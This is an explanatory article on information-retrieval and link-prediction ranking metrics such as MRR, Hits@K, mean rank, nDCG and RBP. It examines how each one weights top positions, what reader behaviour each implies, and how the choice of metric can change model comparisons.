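# Focus on the top in ranking metrics: how reciprocal rank and top-K measures weight positions, and what this does to model comparisons

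## How ranked lists are scored

A ranking metric reduces the ordered lists that a system returns to one number, so that people can compare systems. Search engines, recommender systems and models that fill gaps in databases of facts all return such lists. Most of the common metrics give far more weight to the first few positions of a list than to all the others. Two models can therefore switch order when the metric changes, even if their outputs stay the same.

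The simplest search task to score is the known-item search, in which a user wants to find a particular document they half remember. Paul Kantor and Ellen Voorhees describe such a test in Voorhees and Harman's *The Fifth Text REtrieval Conference (TREC-5)* (1997), the proceedings of a 1996 workshop that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) co-sponsored. Five NIST staff members each wrote ten queries, including a request for theft data on the Chevrolet Corsica. They tried to make sure that only one document in the 1994 Federal Register, the US government's journal of rules and notices, answered each query. Every competing system then ranked its best 1,000 documents for each query.

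Link prediction produces the same kind of list. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, such as (Paris, capital of, France). A link-prediction model receives an incomplete triple, such as (Paris, capital of, ?), and ranks every entity in the graph as a possible answer. Accuracy and similar measures, which count right and wrong verdicts, need triples known to be false. Knowledge graphs typically contain none, and because the graphs are always incomplete, a missing triple is not necessarily false. Hoyt, Berrendorf and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction*, give this as part of the reason the field had used rank-based metrics almost exclusively for ten years.

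### From a test query to a rank

An item's rank is its position in the list, where 1 is the best. In link prediction, most researchers compute ranks with a procedure that Bordes, Usunier and colleagues used for their model TransE in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data* (2013). They take a fact that the model has not seen in training, remove its head, and put each entity of the graph in the empty place in turn. The model scores every resulting triple, and the rank is the correct entity's position when the scores are sorted from best to worst. They then do the same with the tail, so each test fact yields two ranks. Their data set FB15k, a sample of the database Freebase, has 14,951 entities and 59,071 test facts, which gives 118,142 ranks, each between 1 and 14,951.

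Many queries have more than one right answer. Suppose the test fact is that France contains Lyon, and the model ranks Paris and Marseille ahead of Lyon. Lyon gets rank 3 even though all three answers are correct. Filtered ranking, which Bordes and colleagues proposed in the same paper, corrects this. Before computing the rank, the evaluator removes every other candidate that would complete a fact already listed in the training, validation or test data. If the data include the facts that France contains Paris and Marseille, Lyon moves up to rank 1.

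Filtering also shortens the list, by a different amount for each query. *On the Ambiguity of Rank-Based Evaluation of Entity Alignment or Link Prediction* (Berrendorf, Faerman and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a toy graph of four entities, three of which correctly complete the same query. When the evaluator tests one of the three, filtering removes the other two. Two candidates remain, so the worst possible rank is 2.

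Filtering has a large effect on real data. On FB15k, it improved the average rank that TransE gave to the correct entity from 243 to 125, and raised the share of correct entities in the first ten places from 34.9% to 47.1%. Bordes and colleagues judged that the general trends stayed the same, and TransE led on both measures with and without filtering. But the older model RESCAL moved from fifth of seven to second by the share in the first ten. Filtering can only remove correct answers that are listed in the data, so a correct answer that is missing from the data stays among the candidates and counts as an error.

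Tied scores are a smaller problem, but they still matter. If the correct entity shares the top score with four others, its rank could be anything from 1 to 5. Berrendorf and colleagues found several conventions in published code. An optimistic rank puts the correct entity first among those tied (here 1), a pessimistic rank puts it last (here 5), and what they call the realistic rank is the mean of the two (here 3). Some programs use whatever order the sorting routine produces. Berrendorf and colleagues recommend the realistic rank, because a model that gave every candidate the same score would get a perfect score under the optimistic one.

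Search engines add two complications. A query can have many relevant documents, but reciprocal rank, defined below, depends only on the first one in the list. The list may also end before any relevant document appears. A link-prediction model that ranks every entity always gives the correct one a rank, while a search engine that returns 1,000 documents may not rank any relevant document.

### From many ranks to one number

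A test set produces thousands of ranks, and a results table has room for only a few figures. Moon, Kang and Ko (2026), in *Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion*, divide the work into prediction, which gives the ranks, transformation, which turns each rank into a score, and aggregation, which combines the scores. The middle step is where the common metrics part ways. Write f(r) for the rank score function, the rule that assigns a score to rank r. The metric is then the plain average of f(r) over all test queries:

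- Mean rank uses f(r) = r, the rank itself. A smaller value is better.
- Hits@K uses f(r) = 1 if r is K or better, and 0 otherwise. The average is the share of queries whose correct item lands in the first K places. The usual choices of K include 1 and 10.
- Reciprocal rank (RR) uses f(r) = 1/r, where r is the rank of the first relevant item, and 0 if the list contains no relevant item. Its average over queries is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR).

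Moon and colleagues compute MRR and Hits@5 for an example with two models and three test queries. Model A ranks the correct entities at 1, 2 and 50, and model B ranks them at 2, 2 and 5. Mean rank and Hits@1 can be calculated from the same ranks.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks | 1, 2, 50 | 2, 2, 5 |
| Reciprocal ranks | 1, 0.5, 0.02 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.2 |
| MRR | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Hits@1 | 0.33 | 0 |
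| Hits@5 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Mean rank | 17.7 | 3 |

A is the better model by MRR and Hits@1, but B is better by Hits@5 and mean rank. If A improves on its one bad query from rank 50 to rank 6, its mean rank drops to 3, the same as B's. Its MRR rises only from 0.51 to 0.56, and its Hits@5 does not change because rank 6 is still outside the top 5.

Berrendorf and colleagues consider Hits@K less suitable for comparing models because it does not distinguish between ranks beyond K, even though it is the easiest of these measures to explain and often the closest to what an application needs. Mean rank reflects every change in rank, but interpreting it requires knowing the number of candidates. A mean rank of 10 may be excellent among a million entities, but it is about what random guessing achieves among 20. Like Hits@K, MRR always falls between 0 and 1, and like mean rank, it changes whenever the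 correct item moves, though the change may be small. Berrendorf and colleagues call it a soft version of Hits@K.

The same disagreement appears in published results. In the filtered results of Bordes and colleagues on FB15k, RESCAL beat SME(bilinear) on Hits@10, by 44.1% to 41.3%, but had a much worse mean rank, 683 against 158. So RESCAL put the correct entity in the first ten places more often, but must have ranked it very far down on many of the remaining queries.

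Researchers have largely settled on metrics that favor the top of the list. *A Survey of Link Prediction in N-ary Knowledge Graphs* (2025), which covers facts with more than two entities, lists MRR and Hits@K as the most common choices. The choice of metric can also influence which version of a model is used in the final comparison, because a metric can be used to decide when to stop training. Berrendorf and colleagues note that link-prediction code often uses MRR for this purpose, whereas Bordes and colleagues had used mean rank.

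### Focus on the top

Yang, Lin and Zhang (2022), in *Rethinking Knowledge Graph Evaluation Under the Open-World Assumption*, name a property that MRR has and mean rank lacks. A metric has a focus on the top if a change of rank near the top alters the score more than an equal change further down. (Many writers call such a metric top-heavy.) In the paper's figures, reciprocal rank falls from 1 to 0.5 when the correct item slips from rank 1 to rank 2, but only from 0.01 to about 0.0099 when it slips from rank 100 to rank 101. The first loss is about 5,000 times as large as the second.

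Under reciprocal rank, an item loses more by slipping from first place to second than by falling from second place to the end of the list, however long the list is. Mean rank changes by the same amount for a one-place drop anywhere in the list. Hits@K changes only when an item crosses between rank K and rank K + 1. Yang and colleagues treat a smaller K as a stronger focus on the top. Other metrics weight the top less heavily than reciprocal rank does. For example, normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) discounts relevant items by the logarithm of their rank.

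Craswell (2016) points out in the encyclopedia entry *Mean Reciprocal Rank* that MRR is not a shallow measure, because its value changes whenever the required document moves, even below the first few places. This sets MRR apart from Hits@K, but a change of 0.0001 on one query will hardly ever decide a comparison between two models.

### Where reciprocal rank came from

Scoring a list by the reader's effort is older than reciprocal rank. Cooper (1968), in *Expected search length*, proposed counting the irrelevant documents a user can expect to read before finding as many relevant ones as they want, whether one, several or all. The count is an expectation because retrieval systems often placed several documents on the same level, in no particular order. If three irrelevant documents are on higher levels, and the wanted document shares its level with four other irrelevant ones, the user will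 read between three and seven irrelevant documents first, and five on average. When there are no ties and the user wants just one relevant document, the search length is the rank of the first relevant document minus one. Diaz (2023), in *Best-Case Retrieval Evaluation*, counts the relevant document too, so the search length equals its rank.

Kantor and Voorhees used the reciprocal of the target document's rank for the known-item task at TREC-5, partly because a document missing from a system's 1,000 results had no rank. The organizers entered such documents in their tables at a nominal rank of 2,000. With 49 usable queries, a single missing document adds about 41 to the mean rank, so the average mostly reflects an arbitrary number. Leaving these documents out of the average would not penalize the system for missing them. The reciprocal measure gives a missing document a score of 0, and scores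 stay between 0 and 1 whatever the length of the list.

Another stated reason for using reciprocal rank was that it was comparable with average precision, a standard measure in the other TREC tasks that workshop participants already knew. Precision is the share of documents seen so far that are relevant, and average precision is the mean of the precision values at the ranks of all relevant documents. If the only relevant document is at rank r, precision at that rank is 1/r, so average precision equals reciprocal rank.

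Diaz writes that the reciprocal was meant to emphasize rank changes at the top of the list and to model a searcher's impatience. In the original report, Kantor and Voorhees wanted to minimize the difference between finding a document at rank 750 and finding it at rank 900, which is about 0.0002 under the reciprocal. Both descriptions fit the same curve. By 2001, the NIST slide *Known Item Search Evaluation* stated that the reciprocal "emphasizes differences that matter", though which differences matter, and to whom, is the point in dispute.

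Diaz notes that reciprocal rank and search length always agree on which of two lists is better for a single query, because 1/r gets smaller whenever r gets larger. They can disagree only when someone averages over several queries and has to decide how much a gain on one is worth against a loss on another. If every document found has some value and every document read takes some effort, then how much it matters to find a document at all, compared with finding it early, depends on the effort of reading. Kantor and Voorhees concluded that there is "no single measure which covers all reasonable opinions" about that effort.

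Kantor and Voorhees also tried a comparison that doesn't require deciding how to weigh finding a wanted document against the effort of reading. They imagined one analyst per query, all reading down their lists at the same pace, and plotted the number of wanted documents found against the number read. If one system's curve is above the other's everywhere, that system is better on those queries however finding and reading are weighed. If the curves cross, neither system is better without further assumptions. On the most badly garbled version of the Federal Register, the system from the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology led almost everywhere, but a system from George Mason University briefly overtook it near the end. Kantor and Voorhees thought the crossing was probably not statistically significant, but it meant that this comparison alone couldn't show the Swiss system was better.

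A metric such as MRR always gives a comparison between two models, even when their curves cross, because its rank score function sets in advance how much each position in the list counts. This leaves open when a better score means a better model.

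## How much each metric reacts at each rank

A rank score function f(r) assigns a value to a relevant item at each rank r. If the item slips one place, to rank r + 1, the score drops by f(r) − f(r + 1). The drops at all ranks make up the metric's sensitivity profile. This profile is simplest to derive when each query has exactly one relevant item, as in link prediction.

### One relevant item

When an item slips from rank r to r + 1, its reciprocal rank falls by 1/r − 1/(r + 1), which equals 1/(r(r + 1)). Past the first few ranks this is close to 1/r², so an item ten times further down the list loses about a hundredth as much from the same slip. Hits@K falls by 1 if the item was at rank K and otherwise doesn't change, while mean rank gets worse by 1 at every rank.

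The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen relevant item ranks ahead of a randomly chosen irrelevant one. For a single relevant item at rank r among n candidates, Rendle (2019), in *Evaluation Metrics for Item Recommendation under Sampling*, writes it as (n − r)/(n − 1). Each position the item drops lowers AUC by 1/(n − 1), so moving it from rank 101 to rank 100 raises AUC as much as moving it from rank 2 to rank 1. With a fixed number of candidates, AUC is mean rank reversed and rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so both metrics always order models the same way.

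Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) adds up the relevance of the items in a list, each divided by a logarithm that grows with its rank. If relevance is binary, a relevant item at rank r contributes 1/log2(r + 1). Normalized DCG (nDCG) divides this sum by the highest sum that any ordering of the same items could reach. With one relevant item, the highest sum is 1, so nDCG is 1/log2(r + 1). First place is worth 1.58 times as much as second under nDCG, and twice as much under reciprocal rank.

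Rank-biased precision (RBP) uses a geometric discount, so a relevant item at rank r contributes (1 − p)p^(r − 1), where p, between 0 and 1, represents the chance that a reader goes on to the next item. If the item slips one rank, the score falls by (1 − p)²p^(r − 1), so the loss at each rank is p times the loss at the rank above.

In link prediction research, Yang and colleagues suggest reporting two metrics alongside MRR as a check, both of which favor the top ranks less strongly. Log-MRR averages 1/log2(r + 1), which is the same as nDCG with one relevant item. p-MRR averages 1/r^p for a chosen p between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the p in RBP). Moon and colleagues use the same power function, 1/r^α, with an adjustable exponent α. Setting α to 1 gives reciprocal rank, and setting it to −1 gives the rank itself. Far down the list, dropping one rank lowers the score by about α/r^(α + 1).

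Score lost when the only relevant item slips one place from rank r:

| Metric | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 10 | r = 100 | r = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal rank | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.0091 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| nDCG, log-MRR | 0.369 | 0.131 | 0.0101 | 0.0003 | 0.000014 |
| 1/r^α, α = 0.5 | 0.293 | 0.130 | 0.0147 | 0.0005 | 0.000016 |
| 1/r^α, α = 0.25 | 0.159 | 0.081 | 0.0132 | 0.0008 | 0.000044 |
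| RBP, p = 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.032 | 0.0054 | 10⁻¹¹ | 6 × 10⁻⁹⁹ |
| Hits@10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AUC, 10,000 candidates | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Mean rank (increase) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The losses in a row, summed over all ranks, equal the difference between the best and worst possible scores. For reciprocal rank, the drop from rank 1 to rank 2 accounts for half of that total, and the drop from rank 1 to rank 10 accounts for nine-tenths. Under nDCG, an item at rank 10 has lost 71% of its first-place score, and an item in last place among 10,000 candidates still scores 0.075. Falling one place lowers reciprocal rank more than nDCG at each of the first six ranks. From rank 7 on it lowers nDCG more, and by rank 1,000 the nDCG loss is more than 14 times as large.

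Reciprocal rank also reacts more than AUC near the top of the ranking and less further down. With 10,000 candidates, the two lose about the same amount when the correct entity drops one place from rank 100. In general, this crossover rank is near the square root of the number of candidates. If a new version of a model moves a correct entity from rank 501 to rank 500, AUC rises by 0.0001 and reciprocal rank by 0.000004, a 25th as much.

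A metric that works with lists of any length has to react less to rank changes far down the list. Hoyt and colleagues ask, among other things, that first place always get the same score, that every worse rank get a lower one, and that scores approach a fixed floor as ranks get worse. Under these conditions, each step down the list lowers the score, but the total loss is limited, so over an endless list the losses have to shrink towards zero. AUC avoids this only because its formula contains the number of candidates. The conditions don't determine how fast the losses shrink, and reciprocal rank, nDCG and the power functions differ in this rate.

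### Top-heaviness is not a single scale

It would be convenient to line metrics up from flat to steep, but their profiles cross. The raw losses also hide some of the shape, because a single relevant item at rank 1 scores only 0.2 under RBP with p = 0.8. It helps to express each score as a share of the score for first place:

| Metric | r = 2 | r = 10 | r = 100 | r = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal rank | 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
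| 1/r^α, α = 0.5 | 71% | 32% | 10% | 3.2% |
| nDCG, log-MRR | 63% | 29% | 15% | 10% |
| RBP, p = 0.8 | 80% | 13% | 0.00000003% | practically 0 |

Over the first ten ranks, RBP is flatter than reciprocal rank. An item that drops from rank 1 to rank 2 loses a fifth of its score under RBP and half under reciprocal rank, and at rank 10 it keeps slightly more of its first-place value under RBP. Each drop from rank r to rank r + 1 removes a fifth of the remaining score under RBP and 1/(r + 1) of it under reciprocal rank, which is less than a fifth from rank 5 onwards. At rank 100, an item has a hundredth of its first-place value under reciprocal rank and less than a billionth under RBP. Which metric is more top-heavy therefore depends on where in the list two models differ.

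The logarithmic discount lowers an item's score more than 1/√r does when the item drops out of first place, but at rank 1,000 it leaves the item with three times as large a share of its top score.

Strictly speaking, Hits@10 does not focus on the top, because it changes only when a result crosses the boundary between ranks 10 and 11. Among Hits@K metrics, only Hits@1 reacts most strongly at rank 1.

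Within the family 1/r^α, a larger exponent always gives the top ranks more weight relative to the rest. Moon and colleagues give an example with three queries, in which one model ranks the correct entities at 1, 2 and 300, and another ranks them at 2, 3 and 10. With α = 1, the first model scores higher, at 0.50 against 0.31. With α = 0.25, the second scores higher, at 0.72 against 0.69, because its lead on the third query is now larger than the first model's combined lead on the other two.

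Small exponents also narrow the range of scores. With α = 0.25 and 10,000 candidates, even the worst rank scores 0.1. Moon and colleagues correct this by stretching the scores so that last place always gets 0 and first place 1. For any one query, stretching multiplies all the losses by the same number (here 1.11), so the balance between the top and the rest of the list stays the same.

### Several relevant items

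When a query has several relevant items, how much the score changes when one of them moves can depend on where the others are. *Recall, Robustness, and Lexicographic Evaluation* (Diaz, Ekstrand and Mitra, 2023) writes the common metrics in a shared form that makes this visible. Each relevant item contributes the product of two factors. The first, called exposure, depends only on the item's rank. The second depends on the number of relevant items, m, and on whether the item is the first, second or i-th relevant one in the list.

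Average precision and reciprocal rank have the same exposure, 1/r, but differ in the second factor. For reciprocal rank, this factor is 1 for the first relevant item and 0 for all others. For average precision, it is i/m for the i-th of m relevant items. If that item drops from rank r to r + 1 by swapping places with an irrelevant one, average precision falls by i/(m·r(r + 1)). For a given r, the loss is larger when more relevant items are ranked above the one that drops, because they raise the precision at its rank.

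*Expected reciprocal rank for graded relevance* (2009) points out that DCG gives an item in a given position the same gain and discount "independently of the documents shown above it". The paper calls this a drawback. Someone who has already found a good answer may have little use for another one further down. The paper introduced expected reciprocal rank (ERR), which assumes that a reader goes down the list and stops at the first satisfying item. ERR is the expected value of 1 divided by the rank where the reader stops. Each item has a probability of satisfying the reader, which depends on its relevance. An item at rank r contributes 1/r, times its own probability, times the probability that no earlier item satisfied the reader. If every relevant item is certain to satisfy, ERR becomes reciprocal rank.

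To compare the metrics, take 1,000 candidates of which three are relevant, and let one of the three slip from rank 10 to rank 11. The other two are either ahead of it, at ranks 1 and 2, or behind it, at ranks 100 and 200. For ERR, suppose that each relevant item satisfies the reader with a probability of 0.5. The scores then fall by these amounts:

| Metric | Others at ranks 1 and 2 | Others at ranks 100 and 200 |
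|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal rank | 0 | 0.0091 |
| ERR | 0.0011 | 0.0045 |
| nDCG | 0.0047 | 0.0047 |
| RBP, p = 0.8 | 0.0054 | 0.0054 |
| AUC | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| Average precision | 0.0091 | 0.0030 |

ERR and average precision are both built on 1/r, but good results near the top make ERR less sensitive to what follows and average precision more sensitive. So when queries have several answers, the discount function alone doesn't determine how top-heavy a metric is. The number of relevant items also affects nDCG, which divides by the best possible sum. With one relevant item, the same slip would lower nDCG by 0.0101.

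McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, compare AUC with the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which average precision estimates from a finite list. When an irrelevant item is directly ahead of a relevant one, swapping the two raises AUC by the same amount anywhere in the list. They prove that the swap raises AUPRC more when the pair is nearer the top. They conclude that the choice between the two metrics should depend on whether mistakes near the top matter more, not on how rare the relevant items are, although many researchers believe that rarity matters.

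The statement about AUC is correct, but the one about AUPRC needs a condition. If a swap moves the i-th relevant item up one place to rank r, average precision gains i/(m·r(r + 1)), which is the precision at rank r, i/r, divided by m(r + 1). This gain is sure to shrink further down the list if precision does not rise along the way. Precision usually doesn't rise in a reasonable ranking, but it can. Suppose a list has two relevant items, at ranks 11 and 13, which gives an average precision of 0.122. Moving the first up to rank 10 raises it to 0.127, while moving the second up to rank 12 raises it to 0.129. The swap further down gains more, so the theorem as McDermott and colleagues state it does not hold for every ranking.

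Single slips are not the only way to measure how a metric reacts. Diaz and colleagues use two extreme moves. Their precision orientation is the loss when one relevant item falls from first place almost to the end of the list, where all the other relevant items already are. Their recall orientation starts from a perfect ranking and is the loss when the last relevant item falls to the very end. For five relevant items among 100,000 candidates, the definitions give these values:

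| Metric | Precision orientation | Recall orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal rank | 1.00 | 0 |
| nDCG | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Average precision | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Average precision reacts equally to both moves, which may surprise readers who know it as a top-heavy metric. Losing the fifth of five answers lowers the score as much as losing the only one that was easy to find. The order of the three metrics reverses between the columns, and Diaz and colleagues find the same pattern for other numbers of relevant items, up to 15.

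### Formal definitions of top-heaviness

Researchers have also tried to define top-heaviness formally, but their definitions include metrics that most people would not call top-heavy. In *Ranking Evaluation Metrics from a Group-Theoretic Perspective*, Balestra, Mayr and Müller (2024) study swaps of two items in a ranking, where the width of a swap is the distance between the two positions. They take two swaps of the same width, one entirely ahead of the other, and call a metric sensitive if the two swaps lead to different scores in some ranking.

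The definition is meant to identify metrics that give more weight to the first part of a ranking, but it only requires that the effects differ. A metric with all its weight on the last few places would pass. The mean rank of the relevant items would also pass, because it changes when a relevant item is swapped with an irrelevant one but not when two irrelevant items further down are swapped.

Balestra and colleagues also define the opposite property. A metric is width-swap-dependent if all swaps of the same width, applied to the correct order, have the same effect. Kendall's τ is one example. It compares two complete orderings by counting the pairs of items that they put in opposite orders. Swapping two items d places apart reverses exactly 2d − 1 pairs, wherever the items are in the list. In a list of ten items, swapping the first two lowers τ from 1 to 0.956, and so does swapping the last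 two. Spearman's ρ, another measure of agreement between orderings, has the same property.

Diaz and colleagues use "top-heavy" in another sense. They call a metric top-heavy if counting relevant items that the judges overlooked never lowers the score, provided those items all rank ahead of the ones the judges marked. This definition is useful for studying incomplete judgments, but a discount that falls in a straight line, such as 1 − r/n, also meets it, even though its sensitivity profile is flat.

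Focus on the top, as Yang and colleagues describe it, is stricter than either of these. In terms of the profile, it requires the loss at each rank to be smaller than the loss at the rank before. When only one item is relevant, reciprocal rank, nDCG, RBP and every function 1/r^α with α > 0 meet this requirement, while AUC, mean rank and Hits@K for K above 1 do not.

### Larger and random moves

Replacing one version of a system with another usually moves items by more than one place. *A Theoretical Framework for Risk Analysis of Stochastic Rankers* (Ganguly, 2026) studies systems that deliberately reorder their results at random, for example to give different providers a fair share of attention. Among other things, it examines how much reciprocal rank can be expected to rise or fall if the only relevant document starts at rank k in a list of M.

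In the simplest case, the document is equally likely to land on any of the other M − 1 ranks. Averaging |1/k − 1/r| over these ranks gives

(2H(k − 1) − H(M) + (M − 2k + 2)/k) / (M − 1),

where H(n) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, and H(0) is 0. (The simplified formula in the paper has 1 in place of the last 2, a slip in the algebra that makes little difference to the results.) In a list of 100, the expected changes are:

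| Starting rank | 1 | 2 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected change in reciprocal rank | 0.958 | 0.463 | 0.088 | 0.038 | 0.042 |

The expected change in reciprocal rank drops quickly at first, then levels off and rises slightly in the second half of the list. A document at rank 100 has a reciprocal rank of only 0.01, but it may move near the top. About two-thirds of its expected change comes from the one-in-ten chance of reaching the first ten places. So reciprocal rank can change a lot when a document moves from deep in the list to near the top.

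Most reordering is more local than this. Ganguly also considers moves whose probability falls exponentially with distance, at a rate β, and proves that the expected change is at most of the order of 1/(βk), whatever the length of the list. This limit is loose for documents far from the top. With β = 1 and a starting rank of 10, the limit is 0.158, while the actual expected change is about 0.017. Short moves far down the list follow the 1/r² pattern of the sensitivity profile, so their effect shrinks faster than the limit does.

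### What happens as lists grow

Search engines and recommenders may have to rank millions of items, and a discount that works well for a hundred items may behave differently at that scale. *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2013) studies nDCG as the list grows without limit. It assumes that items are drawn independently at random from one source, so the number of relevant items grows in proportion to the length of the list.

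Their first result is that, with the usual logarithmic discount, the nDCG of every ranking method, including a random one, approaches 1 as the list grows. The logarithm changes so slowly that nearly all of the total weight in a very long list lies far down, where the discount hardly varies from one item to the next. The order of the items then has little effect on the sum. But nDCG approaches 1 slowly. If one item in ten is relevant, a random order has an expected nDCG of about 0.70 for 10,000 items, 0.82 for a million and 0.88 for a billion.

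A score of 0.88 for random guessing is hard to interpret, but it doesn't make comparisons impossible. Wang and colleagues call two ranking methods consistently distinguishable if, beyond some list length, the same one almost certainly keeps the better score however much longer the list becomes. They prove that nDCG with a logarithmic discount achieves this for any two methods that differ substantially, given a smoothness condition. The gap between the two scores shrinks, but random variation shrinks faster. They then replace the logarithm with steeper discounts:

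| Discount | Value that nDCG approaches | Does it separate different methods? |
|---|---|---|
| 1/log(r + 1) | 1 for every method | Yes |
| 1/r^β, with β between 0 and 1 | Usually a different value for each method | Yes, under fairly mild conditions |
| 1/r | The share of relevant items at the very top | Not known |
| 1/r^(1 + ε) or steeper, with ε above 0 | None | No |

The reciprocal rank discount, 1/r, is the borderline case. With it, the metric's limit depends only on the items a method scores highest, so two methods that are equally good on those items approach the same value, however much they differ elsewhere. Wang and colleagues could neither prove nor disprove that this discount still separates such methods, though they suspect it does so poorly.

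Discounts steeper than this fail because their total weight is finite. With 1/r², the first item holds 61% of all the weight in an endless list, so the score depends largely on whether that item happens to be relevant, and adding more items doesn't average out the luck. RBP's geometric discount and nDCG with a fixed cutoff, such as the first ten places, have the same problem. A cutoff that grows with the list, such as the first fifth of it, avoids this.

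Wang and colleagues tested this on search data for 40 popular queries with 5,000 web documents each, and measured relevance by number of clicks. They compared two trained ranking models with a function that scored documents at random. The logarithmic discount separated them by small margins, and 1/√r separated them clearly. With the very steep discount 2^(−r), the random function scored about as well as the trained models.

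These results apply to a single very long list with many relevant items. Link prediction typically has one correct entity per query after filtering. nDCG does not approach 1 in that case, and it slowly falls towards 0 if the entity's rank worsens in proportion to the number of candidates. Benchmarks also average over many queries (118,142 for FB15k), which evens out much of the random variation that a steep discount leaves in a single list's score. The analysis explains why a steep metric needs many queries for a stable comparison, but it is not a reason to avoid MRR on a large test set.

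## Who reads the list, and how far down

The usual argument for weighting the top is that a metric should reflect what readers get, and readers seldom go far down a ranked list, so an item that few of them reach should add little to the score. In *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, Moffat (2022) more generally treats a metric as representing how useful a result list is to some population of users, with most metrics corresponding to a model of how those users go through the list. Each discount in the previous section therefore implies a certain kind of reader, whom we can compare with real readers.

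### From a discount to a reader

Suppose a query has one relevant item, at rank r. Each reader starts at the top and stops somewhere, regardless of what they have found so far. A reader finds the item if they reach rank r, so the average success rate is the share of readers who get that far. Any rank score function f that starts at 1 and never rises can serve as that share. The loss from a one-place slip, f(r) − f(r + 1), is then the share of readers who stop right after rank r, so the sensitivity profile shows where readers stop. Diaz and colleagues similarly interpret their exposure factor as proportional to the probability that a user reaches a given rank.

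For a list of 1,000 items, the metrics imply these readers:

| Metric | Stop after the first item | Read at least 10 | Read at least 100 | Mean number read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal rank | 50% | 10% | 1% | 7.5 |
| nDCG | 37% | 29% | 15% | 123 |
| RBP, p = 0.8 | 20% | 13% | practically none | 5 |
| Hits@10 | none | 100% | none | 10 |
| AUC | 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 500 |

MRR is therefore an average of Hits@K over readers with different values of K, half of whom read only the first result (K = 1). Under nDCG's weights, a tenth of readers go through all 1,000 results, which few people searching the web do. Cutting nDCG off at rank 10 or 20 removes these readers.

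RBP assumes that a reader goes on to the next item with probability p, so the reader reaches rank r with probability p^(r − 1). Adding up these probabilities gives the mean number of items read, 1 + p + p² + … = 1/(1 − p), which is two items for p = 0.5, five for p = 0.8 and twenty for p = 0.95. The expected number of relevant items found is the sum of p^(r − 1) over the ranks of the relevant items. Dividing this by the mean number read, which is the same as multiplying by 1 − p, gives RBP, the number of relevant items found per item read.

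Reciprocal rank corresponds to a reader who becomes more likely to continue the further down the list they get. A reader who has reached rank r continues to the next item with probability r/(r + 1), which is 50% after the first item, 91% after the tenth and 99% after the hundredth.

Real readers presumably also react to what they find. The reader behind expected reciprocal rank stops at the first item that satisfies them. To see what this changes, take the chance that a reader gets as far as rank 10 in two different lists:

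| Reader | Relevant items at ranks 1 and 2 | Nothing relevant before rank 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at the first relevant item | 0% | 100% |
| Satisfied by each relevant item with probability 0.5 | 25% | 100% |
| Goes on with probability 0.8 | 13% | 13% |
| Always reads ten items | 100% | 100% |

Reciprocal rank can also be derived from a reader who stops at the first relevant item. This reader finds one useful item after reading r items, a rate of 1/r per item read. Moffat describes metrics in the same units, as expected utility per document inspected. But someone who cares about the reader's effort would average r itself. In the earlier example, this reader goes through 53 candidates with model A and 9 with model B to find the same three answers, yet A has the better MRR. Both calculations assume the same reading behaviour, so the choice between MRR and mean rank depends on whether we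 want to measure what the reader gains per item or how much the reader has to read.

### What first place is worth

Reciprocal rank follows directly from the assumption that users value a first relevant document at rank 1 d times as much as one at rank d, which is stated in *Categorical, Ratio, and Professorial Data* (Moffat, 2023). In the 2022 paper, Moffat imagines a search company whose users are in a hurry and want a single correct result. Its market research finds that they would pay 1 cent for a page with a relevant document in first place, half a cent if the first relevant document is in second place, a third of a cent for third place and a quarter for fourth. For ten sample queries the company could charge 6.75 cents, or 0.675 cents per query, and 0.675 is also the MRR.

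The survey is imaginary, but a real one would have to find the same preferences for reciprocal rank to match how searchers value results. Reciprocal rank gives ten queries answered at rank 10 the same total score as one query answered at rank 1. It also gives two queries answered at rank 2 the same total as one answered at rank 1 and one never answered. I suspect many searchers would prefer the two second places, and those who do don't value results the way reciprocal rank requires. Under the logarithmic discount, the two second places score a total of 1.26, and the other pair scores 1.

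Moffat defends the steep drop in 1/r by asking whether a user would really feel a slip from rank 99 to rank 100 as much as a slip from rank 1 to rank 2. A person reading from the top surely would not, which counts against averaging plain ranks for such readers. However, this does not favor 1/r over other metrics that focus on the top, since they all make the later slip smaller. Moffat adds that if the plain rank reflected what users find useful, researchers would have been using it for decades. This argument is weaker, because link-prediction researchers did report mean rank, and a field's habits are poor evidence of what its users value.

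### Evidence from people

*Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) traces the traditional discounts to the way people browse, citing eye-tracking studies of web search from 2004 and 2007. Eye tracking records which results people look at, so it comes close to measuring the share of readers who reach each rank.

Clicks are harder to interpret. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* that, according to research on search engines, a document's position may influence users regardless of its content. Some clicks on the first result therefore happen because it is first. A weaker document in that position would still draw some of those clicks, so a metric fitted to them would count attention as usefulness.

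In other experiments, researchers ask people directly to compare results. Moffat describes one by Sakai and Zeng from 2019, in which people saw two result pages side by side and said which was more relevant overall. The researchers then calculated how often each metric matched these preferences. Moffat expects experiments of this kind to establish which metrics suit which applications and groups of users.

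They can do so only in part, because on a single query with one relevant document, all metrics that give a better rank a higher score will rate the same page higher. To test the 1/r curve itself, an experimenter would have to ask about trade-offs between queries, such as whether two second places are better than a first place and a failure. A side-by-side display may also change how people read, because someone asked to compare two pages is likely to look at results they would normally never reach.

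Evidence that attention falls with rank supports giving the top positions more weight. It does not establish how much more, and the weighting curves in common use differ widely.

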